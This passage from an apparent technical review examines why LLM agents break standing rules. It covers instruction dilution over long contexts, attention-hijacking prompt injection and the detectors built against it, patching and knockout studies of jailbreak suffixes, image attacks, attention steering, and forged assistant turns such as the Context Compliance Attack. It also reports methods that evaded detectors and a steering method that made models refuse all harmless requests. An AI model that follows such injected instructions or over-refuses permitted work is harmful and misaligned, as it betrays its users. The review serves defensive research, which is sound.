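Grok's lower refusal rate did not make it more dangerous in this test, because it was losing the ability to complete any task. At 200,000 tokens, it scored zero on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so it was not simply becoming more careful. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some refusals. Eliav's results support this suspicion. When Eliav asked models to confirm a false statement about the fictional universe, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 0% of the time with 2,000 tokens of context and 90% with 128,000. The questions were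 about invented stars and guilds, so safety can hardly have been the reason.

Padding between the task and the model's answer did more harm than the same amount of padding before the task. Since the number of tokens was equal, this is evidence that the distance between task and answer matters. However, only two models were tested, and the padding was random text, which a real session would rarely contain.

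These tests involve no pressure from the user. A long session can give a hostile user more opportunities to wear down a refusal, and *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 13 models in sessions averaging 14.7 turns. The simulated users reframed refused requests, claimed to have approval or simply asked again, and some attacks came through tool results. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Most of these attacks depend on what the earlier turns contain, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of length itself.

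### Many instructions at once

An agent's system prompt can contain dozens of rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) describes IFScale, a test of how the number of instructions affects how well models follow them. In the test, a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500. Some models included a steadily smaller share as the list grew, while others were almost perfect up to a threshold and then declined quickly.

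That limit has since risen considerably. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test on newer models. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, extended the list to 10,000 words because the new models included all 500. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when the list reached about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a list of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% at almost every length up to 5,000.

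These scores are averages across all the rules, and a list of required words is unusually easy to follow because the model can work through it like a checklist. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words still leaves out 50. An average of 99% may be too low for a rule such as "ask before deleting".

In Eliav's test, the model had to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word limit, a number of paragraphs and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav counted an answer only if it obeyed every rule.

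| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Some of this decline is simple multiplication. If a model obeys each rule with probability p, and one failure doesn't affect another, then

probability of obeying all n rules = pⁿ

For Claude Sonnet 5, the 94% at 10 rules corresponds to a p of 99.4%. If p stayed there, the model would obey all 40 rules 77% of the time. The measured 24% corresponds to a p of 96.5%, so the model also became less likely to obey each individual rule. Eliav found a similar collapse by 80 rules when counting only the five permanent ones. The rules may have become harder to obey because dozens of required words are harder to fit into an essay with a fixed word limit. Such conflicts make the test a poor guide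 to rules that rarely interact, like one about a landlord and one about invoices.

Putting the rules in the system prompt protects them from many kinds of truncation, but it had no consistent effect on compliance in Eliav's tests with 160 rules. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

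Kutomanov avoided conflicts between rules by using a meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, and about half as many when every word needed replacing. Real instructions are harder to follow than those in either test. Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a benchmark built from the instructions of working agents, in which the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of them.

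### Many turns

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) traces a widely shared curve, which shows compliance collapsing between turn 5 and turn 20, to an illustrative example in a blog post. The curve is therefore not based on measurements.

Experiments find that models follow rules less reliably as conversations get longer. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which users add formatting rules over a conversation of up to 20 turns. On average, three models satisfied 81% of the rules at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points, so part of the difficulty was finding rules scattered across the conversation.

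*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 50 turns, using rules taken from real conversations and a model to judge the answers. It tested 11 models, most of them open. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns. An answer counts as accurate only if it obeys every rule in force.

| Rules in force | Average fall, all models | Fall for the best model |
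|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | 12% or less |
| Three, from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more added | 63% | 40% |

The last row mixes the effect of more turns with the effect of more rules, because the conversation starts with one rule and ends with three. The averages may also include some cases where the rules had been deleted. When a conversation outgrew a model's window, the researchers used a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest text, and in the first two rows that text contained the rules.

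In some of the study's conversations, the user replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so the length of the conversation, in tokens or turns, was not enough on its own to stop the models from following a rule. Each replacement shortened the distance to the current rule and reset the number of answers written since it appeared.

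After each replacement, accuracy usually fell faster than it had at the start. This may be partly because the earlier answers, which follow the old rule, remain in the context as examples. If the email assistant's user repeated the instruction about the landlord at turn 41, the model would probably follow it about as well as it did on the first turn. But the effect might fade sooner if the assistant had already moved some of the landlord's messages.

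## Attention hijacking: what it means and how it is measured

Most of the text that weakens the landlord rule in a long session does so by accident. But anyone can email the user, and a sender may write an email to make the assistant ignore its instructions. Security writers often call this hijacking the model's attention, a phrase with two meanings.

### Behaviour and internal weights

Used loosely, "attention hijacking" means only that the model followed the wrong text. Include Security's *Improving LLM Security Against Prompt Injection* (2024), a consultancy's guide for developers, explains that an injection works if the attacker gets the model to focus more on the user prompt than on the system prompt. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, lists wording that makes an instruction "dominate the model's attention". People who use the term this way have usually seen what an agent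 did and are guessing at the cause. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the similar term "agent hijacking" by outcome alone, as planted instructions leading an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

Attention hijacking, in the measurable sense, is a shift of the model's attention weights from legitimate instructions to an attacker's text. *RouteGuard* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way for poisoned skill files. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) had already applied it to strings that attackers append to harmful requests to get past a model's refusals.

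Attention can move to hostile text without changing what the model does. The 2025 study compared 350 suffixes on 30 harmful instructions and found that suffixes that worked on more instructions hijacked attention more strongly, even among attempts the model refused. An agent could also follow hostile text without much shift in attention, for example if it mistook a line in message 17 for the user's confirmation.

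### How hijacking differs from dilution

Take the attention head from the dilution example, with 50 rule tokens that score 4 and 2,000 neutral tokens that score 0. The rule's share of the attention is 58%. Now an email adds 30 hostile tokens that score 8. Each of them counts e⁸, or about 2,981, compared with 54.6 for a rule token:

share = 50 × e⁴ / (50 × e⁴ + 2,000 + 30 × e⁸) ≈ 2,730 / 94,159 ≈ 2.9%

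Thirty tokens have done roughly what 100,000 neutral tokens would do, but the rest of the attention goes to a different place.

| Text around the rule | Rule | Neutral text | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 neutral tokens | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| 100,000 neutral tokens | 2.7% | 97.3% | 0% |
| 2,000 neutral and 30 hostile tokens | 2.9% | 2.1% | 95% |

In the diluted context, no neutral token gets more than about a thousandth of one percent of the attention, so the head passes on a blend of unrelated material, whereas in the hijacked context it passes on almost nothing but the hostile text. Shortening the context would help only with dilution. In the hijacked context, deleting all 2,000 neutral tokens would raise the rule's share of the attention only from 2.9% to 3.0%.

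The score of 8 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the hostile tokens scored 4, the same as the rule, the rule's share would fall only to 43%. An attacker cannot set scores directly and has to find wording that the model's attention heads score highly.

Xiao and colleagues built a measure that picks up this concentration. They divide a skill file into chunks and record how much attention each one receives from the tokens of the response:

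hijacking score = z(largest share) + z(lead over the next chunk) − z(evenness of the spread)

Here z converts each quantity to a common scale. Poisoned files were sorted into five groups by how much the score rose. The model produced the attacker's result in 25% of cases in the lowest group, 42 to 67% in the three middle groups, and 100% in the highest. This is a correlation, and the same feature of a file could have caused both the rise in score and the attacker's result.

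The average shifts in real models are much smaller than in the example. In *RouteGuard*, the malicious text's share of attention rose by 0.0014 and the trusted text's fell by 0.0013. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of attacks on automatic grading systems, averaged attention over all layers and heads and found that a planted instruction lowered the rubric's share by about 0.001. It also compared three defensive instructions and found that those that drew more attention did not necessarily protect the grader better.

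Averaging attention over all heads can hide a large change in a few. *IterInject* (2026) examined Qwen3.5-27B on 90 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as banking and some tool results contain injections. In a few heads, successful injections received substantially more attention than failed ones. With so many heads and only 90 attacks, some might differ by chance. A more convincing test would select heads on one set of examples and check whether the difference holds on another.

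### Attention Tracker

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, ran such a test. They found that in certain heads, attention moves from the original instruction to the injected one, and named this the distraction effect. Their detector looks for it just before the model writes its answer. For each head, it takes the last token of the input, which has the most direct influence on the output, and adds up the attention weights from that token to the N tokens of the instruction:

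attention to instruction = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N

To find the heads that respond to attacks, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with an instruction to say a particular word. They made an attack version of each sentence by adding a command to ignore the instruction and say something else. They then calculated each head's mean attention to the instruction, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, for both versions. A head counts as important if

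(μ_normal − 4σ_normal) − (μ_attack + 4σ_attack) > 0

Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.60 of its attention on normal inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Four standard deviations below the normal mean is 0.48, and four above the attack mean is 0.36. The difference is 0.12, which is positive, so the detector keeps the head. If both standard deviations were 0.06, the difference would be 0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08, and the detector would discard the head. This rule is strict and kept only 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, or about three.

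The focus score is the average attention to the instruction over the important heads. If it falls below a threshold, the detector rejects the input.

Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of short prompts, using five small open models from 2024 with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its score on one collection fell from 0.99 to 0.82 when it averaged over all of Llama 3's attention heads instead of the selected few.

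A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks if its threshold does not suit the data. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured an AUROC of 1.00 for Attention Tracker on two benchmarks. At the threshold in use, the detector missed no attacks on one benchmark and 69% on the other. Some threshold must have separated attacks from clean inputs almost perfectly on the second benchmark, but setting it would have required labelled examples of that kind. Attackers who optimised their text against the detector evaded it far more often.

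### From short prompts to tool outputs

Hung and colleagues reported that the important heads stay the same across datasets, so a developer could find them once with the 30 sentences. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested this on the same five models with data from agents and built an alternative detector, AttnDA. The table gives AUROC averaged over the models. "Synthetic" means the researchers fitted the detector to artificial sentences like those of Hung and colleagues, and "target" means they fitted it to other examples from the same dataset.

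| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, target | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short single-turn prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (long tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to long, structured tool outputs, and the arithmetic above suggests how length could cause errors. The focus score measures only the attention the instruction receives, so it cannot distinguish hijacking from dilution. A long, harmless bank statement could lower the score as much as a short injection does. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data barely lowered the focus score in Llama 3, so length may matter only beyond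 the lengths they tested.

Length is probably not the whole explanation, because 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B gave the instruction a *larger* share of attention, relative to the data, when the tool result contained an attack. Attention Tracker's selection rule excludes all such heads, which would explain why choosing the heads on AgentDojo itself barely helped.

AttnDA uses every head and gives each one a weight:

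weight = (μ_attack − μ_normal) / (σ²_attack + σ²_normal)

Leaving aside a small correction term, the detector multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds the results. If a head's focus score rises from 0.3 to 0.4 under attack and both variances (σ²) are 0.005, its weight is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. A head whose score falls gets a negative weight, so a shift in either direction can count as evidence of an attack.

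The 0.94 on AgentDojo shows that attention can contain useful information there, but it rests on only 51 cases, which Kawasaki and Lee split between training and testing. AttnDA fits a weight for each of the 336 heads in Qwen2-1.5B, and about a quarter of those weights were unstable in sign when the researchers resampled the training data. The 41.7% is uncertain for the same reason. A head whose attention is unaffected by attacks would still come out positive about half the time. When the researchers trained AttnDA on one of the other three datasets, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. A developer would therefore need attack examples from the agent's own domain.

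### Detecting an injection and predicting its effect

Even a perfect detector of injections may poorly predict what the model will do. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a sentiment-classification task and planted instructions in 500 inputs. The model resisted 322 of them under the most basic version of its instructions and all 500 under the two strongest versions. Attention Tracker rejected every input that the model would have handled correctly. With such a detector, the email assistant would refuse to sort a message because it contained an instruction that the model was going to ignore.

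Qin and colleagues trained one classifier to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it. Both take as input the share of each head's attention that goes to the instruction. The first typically relied on about 10 heads and the second on 100 to 300, with little overlap. Their system rejects an input only if both classifiers flag it. Across the instructions tested, it rejected at most 12.4% of the injections that the model resisted, and successful attacks that got past it never exceeded 3.8% of all attacks.

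*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), a paper from the security company Operant AI, compared five internal signals on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, each consisting of a task followed by external content. Other models judged whether each response had materially followed the attacker's instruction. The table shows each signal's AUROC for separating successful attacks from the harmless inputs, and for separating failed attacks from those same inputs.

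| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe (trained to recognise injections in an agent's latest tool result) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Role probe (how far the external text resembles a system message internally) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| J-Lens (concepts such as "fake" or "injection" in the internal state) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
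| PIShield (trained to separate clean from injected prompts) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield and J-Lens did better on attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to recognise and therefore to reject. Attention Tracker did best on attacks that succeeded, as one would expect if attention to the hostile text is related to following it. Across all attacks, it scored only 0.79 on Qwen and 0.71 on Gemma, and on each model another signal did better.

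These results can be reconciled with those of Qin and colleagues. A focus score can be lower on average for successful attacks and still fall below the threshold for nearly every attack in a simple task. The detector then rejects nearly all of them.

Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with versions that succeeded once they added a sentence presenting the planted instruction as authoritative, so the attacks were not a natural sample. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, where Attention Tracker may have been partly detecting the added sentence. On Qwen they make up only 7%, yet the gap between successful and failed attacks is just as large, so the added sentence is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap. Successful attacks may still differ from failed ones in wording, length or type.

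The inputs were also single prompts with a clearly marked boundary between task and content. The 0.95 therefore does not show that newer models have solved the problem Kawasaki and Lee found with long tool outputs.

### What a detector needs in practice

All of these methods need access to the model's internal state, so only the provider of a closed model could run them, unless it shared a summary such as the focus score. Cost can be a problem even for a provider. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper, tested Attention Tracker on the small open model Gemma-2-9B, citing the expense of experimenting with the detector.

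Reading attention weights also takes a lot of memory. The fast attention routines models normally use never return the full table of weights. A slower routine does, but for every head it stores a table with one row and one column per token. Kawasaki and Lee measured a rise in peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. If the extra 7.9 GB grew with the square of the length, an input of 100,000 tokens would need about 19,000 GB. The detectors use only the table's last row, so specialised code could avoid most of this memory use, but Kawasaki and Lee left that for future work. Some newer models also have fewer weights to read, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where only every fourth layer exposes full attention.

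The harness must give the detector the exact positions of the instruction and data tokens. Kawasaki and Lee found that the original Attention Tracker code got these positions wrong, in some models because it added a second start-of-text token that shifted every position by one. They also found that the code divides attention to the instruction by attention to the instruction and data together, while the published formula just sums attention to the instruction. A threshold taken from one version may therefore give meaningless results in the other.

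An agent's detector also needs a very low false-alarm rate, because it runs on every call. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs and the errors are independent, a job with 100 harmless calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

Kawasaki and Lee's AgentDojo tests also did not cover standing rules, because they counted the user's task as the instruction and included no system prompt. A detector set up this way on the email assistant would track attention to "clear out last month's newsletters" and could miss a loss of attention to the standing rule "ask the user before you delete any message". To monitor that rule, the developer would have to mark its tokens separately and collect examples of attacks that make the assistant break it.

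## Whether a shift of attention causes the change in behaviour

A detector needs only a correlation between attention and attacks. A defence that changes the attention weights will work only if those weights help produce the behaviour. People who blame hijacked attention for an agent's mistake usually assume that they do, on an argument like this:

1. Hostile text draws attention away from the rule.
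2. The model's output depends on what attention passes on.
3. If attention had stayed on the rule and nothing else had changed, the agent would have obeyed.
4. So the shift of attention made the agent break the rule.

Measurements of attention can show that the shift happened, and the output must depend on attention because no other part of the model moves information between tokens. But neither fact shows that the agent would have obeyed its original instructions without the shift. The model's early layers might identify a line in a message as an instruction, and later layers might attend to the line for that reason. The extra attention would then result from that earlier processing, and removing it might have little effect on the behaviour. An attention weight also doesn't show how much a token contributes, since a token with a high weight and a value vector near zero adds almost nothing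 to the output.

In 2019, researchers argued over a similar question, whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could often give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative weights were too easy to find, because Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each input instead of training a model to produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models, the alternative weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They concluded that the answer depends on the task and on what counts as an explanation. Both papers studied small classifiers with a single attention layer, so neither shows whether attention explains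 the behaviour of LLMs.

### Knockout and patching

Two kinds of experiment go beyond correlation by changing the model's internal calculation while leaving the text alone.

Knockout blocks the path from one span of text to another. The experimenter sets the attention scores on that path to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a weight of zero, and runs the model again. In the earlier example of a hijacked attention head, knocking out the 30 hostile tokens would return the rule's share of attention from 2.9% to 58%. If the agent then obeys the rule, the attack needed that path. However, a knockout would also stop an agent from following a legitimate request that received an ordinary amount of attention, because the model could no longer read it. To find out whether the size of the shift matters, the experimenter has to vary the attention weights by degrees.

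Patching copies internal activations from one run of the model into another. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction. As a control, it also copies activations at positions where the two texts are identical, to check whether copying itself changes the answer. If copying activations from a successful attack into a failed one makes it succeed, those activations were enough to change the outcome. Patching a token's full internal state is weaker evidence about attention than patching an attention layer's output, because the full state contains everything the model has computed at that position so far, while the output contains only what attention brought there.

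### Optimised suffixes

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif applied both tests in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. The suffixes are unintelligible strings optimised by a search program. Most experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

In 1,000 successful attacks, the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text after it. Blocking the path to the template tokens just before the model's reply made almost every attack fail. Blocking other paths, such as the one to the first words of the reply, did so only occasionally. When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening to the reply themselves, blocking the path to the template tokens still defeated most attacks for most suffixes. This suggests that the suffix does more than get the model to begin with a word like "Sure".

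The patching test paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request. It copied the attention outputs at the template tokens, in all layers, from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The copied outputs also include what attention gathered from the request and the template, so the patch doesn't isolate the suffix's effect as cleanly as the knockout does.

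To measure how much each span contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. It takes the last token before the reply and compares the span's contribution there, c, with the whole attention output, y:

dominance = (c · y) / (y · y)

Both c and y are lists of numbers, summed over all the heads in a layer. Unlike a raw attention weight, the score also depends on each token's value. Suppose the suffix contributes (4, 0), the request (−1, 1) and the template (1, 1). The total, y, is (4, 2), so y · y is 20. The suffix then scores 16/20, or 0.8, the template 0.3 and the request −0.1. The scores add up to 1, and a negative score means that the span's contribution opposed the total.

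The optimised suffixes had an average dominance score over the upper half of the layers more than 1.5 times that of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. A suffix's dominance in the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which it worked, which leaves much of the difference in success between suffixes unexplained.

The mitigation comes closest to testing the size of the shift. It finds the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and cuts them to a tenth of their strength, without having to locate the suffix.

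| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Fall in MMLU score (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% | 0.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.6 points |

The model can still read the suffix through the other 99% of links, so the suffix's unusually strong influence through a few links does seem to matter. The test reused existing suffixes, so it doesn't show how well the mitigation would work against new ones designed to evade it.

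### Readable injections

These results may not carry over to agents. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, the prompts were short, and the attacks defeated trained refusals rather than standing rules. Attackers also usually write emails in readable text, and even the handwritten jailbreaks in the same study had much lower dominance than the optimised strings.

*IterInject* also altered attention in Qwen3.5-27B during the paper's 90 AgentDojo attacks, which use readable text. It either blocked attention to the injected text in different groups of layers or added a constant to that text's attention scores in layers 31 to 47. The table shows how often the agent's tool calls changed.

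| Change to the injected text's attention | Successful attacks changed | Failed attacks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked in layers 3–27 | 4 of 28 | |
| Blocked in layers 31–47 | 9 of 28 | |
| Blocked in layers 51–63 | 3 of 28 | |
| Scores lowered by 1 | 1 of 28 | |
| Scores lowered by 5 | 6 of 28 | |
| Scores lowered by 10 | 10 of 28 | |
| Scores raised by 1 | | 5 of 32 |
| Scores raised by 10 | | 15 of 32 |

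The effect grows with the size of the change, as expected if attention is a cause. Lowering a token's attention score by 1 cuts its weight relative to other text to roughly 37% of the original, but this changed only one attack. Lowering the score by 10 removes almost all of the weight, yet 18 of the 28 attacks were unaffected, perhaps because the model could still read the text in other layers. The difference between 9 cases and 3 or 4 could also be due to chance.

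Patching individual attention heads gives some evidence that attention plays a causal role. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (2025) studied prompts that combine several questions, where an instruction planted in one can alter the answers to the rest. A few heads had a large effect on the outcome across different instructions and two datasets.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, told models to act as a customer-service assistant and sent them injections such as requests to ignore all previous instructions. When Qwen3-4B complied, they replaced its whole internal state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs in which the model had resisted. Doing this at layer 24 of 36 restored resistance in 90.5% of cases, while replacing only that layer's attention output did so in 21%. Attention must have carried information about the injection to the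 last token at some point, but that information had mostly arrived before layer 24, so a shift of attention in that layer alone can't explain the outcome.

On two agent benchmarks, the same method, patching one token, did no better in Mistral 7B than inserting a random vector of the same size. It was also much weaker when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, restoring resistance in at most 21% of cases. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, it restored resistance in 6% of cases, compared with 4% for a random vector.

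Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, changed agents' behaviour by patching. They paired AgentDojo runs of the same task, one in which the attack succeeded and one in which the agent resisted it. Copying one token's late-layer state from the hijacked run into the resisted one raised attack success to 65%, compared with about 6% for a random direction. Copying the state from the resisted run into the hijacked one lowered attack success to 15%.

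The choice of donor may explain the disagreement. Wen and colleagues used an average over many runs, which can mix differences in topic with the difference between complying and resisting. For injections hidden in retrieved documents on 300 topics, their average donor and a random vector each changed 43% of cases. On a smaller set of such injections, a donor taken from direct attacks changed 95% of cases, while a donor averaged from the set itself changed 16% at the same layer.

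Yu and colleagues also found that edits at a single position become less reliable as the agent takes more steps. Here they moved a state away from the direction typical of hijacked runs instead of copying one. With this edit at layer 24, attacks succeeded in 25% of runs at the first step and 84% of runs at the third step or later. Applying the edit across the whole tool result lowered the overall success rate from 54% to 32%. The injected text stays in the context, so an agent may read it again after the edit.

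There is good evidence that optimised suffixes jailbreak small models by attracting attention. For readable injections, intervening on attention changed a minority of outcomes and editing whole internal states had larger effects, so attention is probably one cause among several. An investigator who finds low attention to the deletion rule in the email assistant's third call still couldn't conclude that the low attention caused it to delete the invoice.

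### Attacks through images

Two studies from spring 2026 examined images altered to manipulate models that accept both images and text. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) report in *Seeing No Evil* that successful attacks cut attention to the system prompt by about 80%. They then restored some of this attention in Qwen-VL by adding a constant to the scores of the system-prompt tokens, leaving the image unchanged.

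| Amount added | Attack success, 50 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 26% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on the loss of attention. The last row supports this, but the largest bias also shortened the model's answers, so some attacks may have failed because the bias disrupted the output in general. The difference between 76% and 84% is only four prompts. Their own detection results also count against the conclusion. They tried to detect attacks by looking for unusually low attention to the system prompt relative to the image, but many attacked inputs were within the normal range. Qwen-VL's system text consists mainly of formatting such as role markers, so the experiment provides little evidence about a written rule.

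Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, studied images that make a model give a fixed reply whatever the user asks. In certain attention heads, the reply still drew mainly on the image when the attack worked with a new question, but this pattern had broken down when the attack failed. An attack designed to strengthen the pattern worked on 96% of unrelated questions in one model, compared with at most 4% for three other attacks. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that the shift of attention causes the change in behaviour, though the attacks used different images and may have differed in other ways.

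### Attention steering

If too little attention to an instruction causes failures, increasing that attention should reduce them. Attention steering adds a bias B to the scores of chosen tokens before softmax, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by e^B. The calculation below uses the earlier example of an attention head with 50 rule tokens, 2,000 neutral tokens and, in the hijacked case, 30 hostile tokens.

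| Bias | Rule's share, hijacked | Rule's share, no attack | Left for neutral text, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 18% | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 62% | 98.7% | 1.3% |

A bias large enough to overcome the attack leaves almost no attention for the rest of the text when there is no attack. For the email assistant, that text includes the messages it has to sort.

SpotLight, a method that Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, propose, reduces this cost by adding a bias only when attention to the instructions falls below a target:

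B = log(target share / current share)

With a target of 10%, a head that gives the instructions 3% of its attention gets a bias of about 1.2, and one that already gives them 10% gets none. On a test of simple checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count, SpotLight raised the share of answers that followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points in seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Over five-turn conversations, accuracy dropped by an average of 9.3% with SpotLight and 18.2% without it, so steering also seems to counter dilution.

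SpotLight also raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 6%, though two of the models answered slightly fewer harmless ones. An older method, PASTA, lowers selected heads' attention to everything except the instructions, and it made two models refuse every harmless request in the test. Setting SpotLight's target too high made the output incoherent in one example, but the target of 10% is too low to undo a strong hijacking. In the worked example, it would raise the rule's share of attention from 2.9% to about 9% and leave the hostile text with 89%.

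Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, apply the same bias in every head. On 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B, this matched or outperformed written instructions alone, earlier attention methods and methods that edit internal states. They also prove, for a simplified model of reasoning, that the influence competing text needs to override the instructions grows by a factor of about

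(m × e^B + k) / (m + k)

where m is the number of instruction rules that apply at that step and k is the number of competing ones. With equal numbers, a bias of 2 makes overriding the instructions about four times as hard. With one instruction rule and 99 competing ones, it adds only 6%. If real models behave similarly, a fixed bias would protect a rule least in a long and crowded context, where dilution is also worst.

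The benefits of steering don't prove that a loss of attention caused the original failures. Extra attention to a rule might help even when the agent went wrong for another reason, such as mistaking who wrote a message.

There seems to be no published test of attention steering against attackers who adapt to it. Guardieiro and colleagues varied the strength of a fixed attack on a small model trained for logic problems, and found that most of the hostile strings needed more repetitions to work when the bias was larger. An attacker with room for more text might therefore be able to offset the bias. In the worked example, the attacker would need about 1,640 hostile tokens instead of 30 to cancel a bias of 4, or fewer if they found wording with higher scores.

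Defences that use internal states have performed poorly against adaptive attacks. Wen and colleagues trained a detector on layer 24 that caught every plain injection at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 48% of injections once they optimised the attack against it. Yu and colleagues tested a fixed edit on Llama 3.1 8B against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it.

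## Session confusion: forged turns and mistaken speakers

An agent can attend closely to a rule and still break it because it misidentifies the speaker, as when the email assistant mistakes a line in message 17 for the user's confirmation.

"Session confusion" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means treating text as if it came from a different speaker, user or session than it did. To check for it, an investigator can ask who produced each piece of text in the context, for which user, and in which session.

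The blog post *"Disregard that!" attacks* uses an old chat-room joke to illustrate a mistaken speaker. Jeff announces that he is leaving his keyboard and that anything he seems to type in the next 25 minutes will really come from Henry. In the next message under Jeff's name, the writer retracts the warning and promises shameful admissions. Readers cannot tell from the name whether Jeff or Henry typed it.

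An agent's software can record the wrong speaker, for example by accepting an earlier assistant reply that the model never wrote. Even when the software labels a tool result correctly, the model may treat it as a user message because it is written like one. A log of the model's exact input can be used to distinguish these failures, because the role marker is wrong only in the first case.

### Histories that never happened

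A model has no memory between calls, so it cannot check whether it wrote an earlier reply in its context. With many APIs, the client (the program that calls the model) stores the conversation and sends it with every request. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) points out that anyone with access to such an API can directly set the earlier assistant replies.

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) call one use of forged turns the Context Compliance Attack. They supplied a history in which the assistant had already discussed a forbidden subject and offered to say more, and then they accepted the offer. They tried 11 harmful tasks on 18 models, with five attempts per task, and counted a task as a success if any attempt worked. The attack succeeded on all 11 tasks with two Llama 3.1 models, on six with OpenAI's o1, and on none with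 two Llama 2 models.

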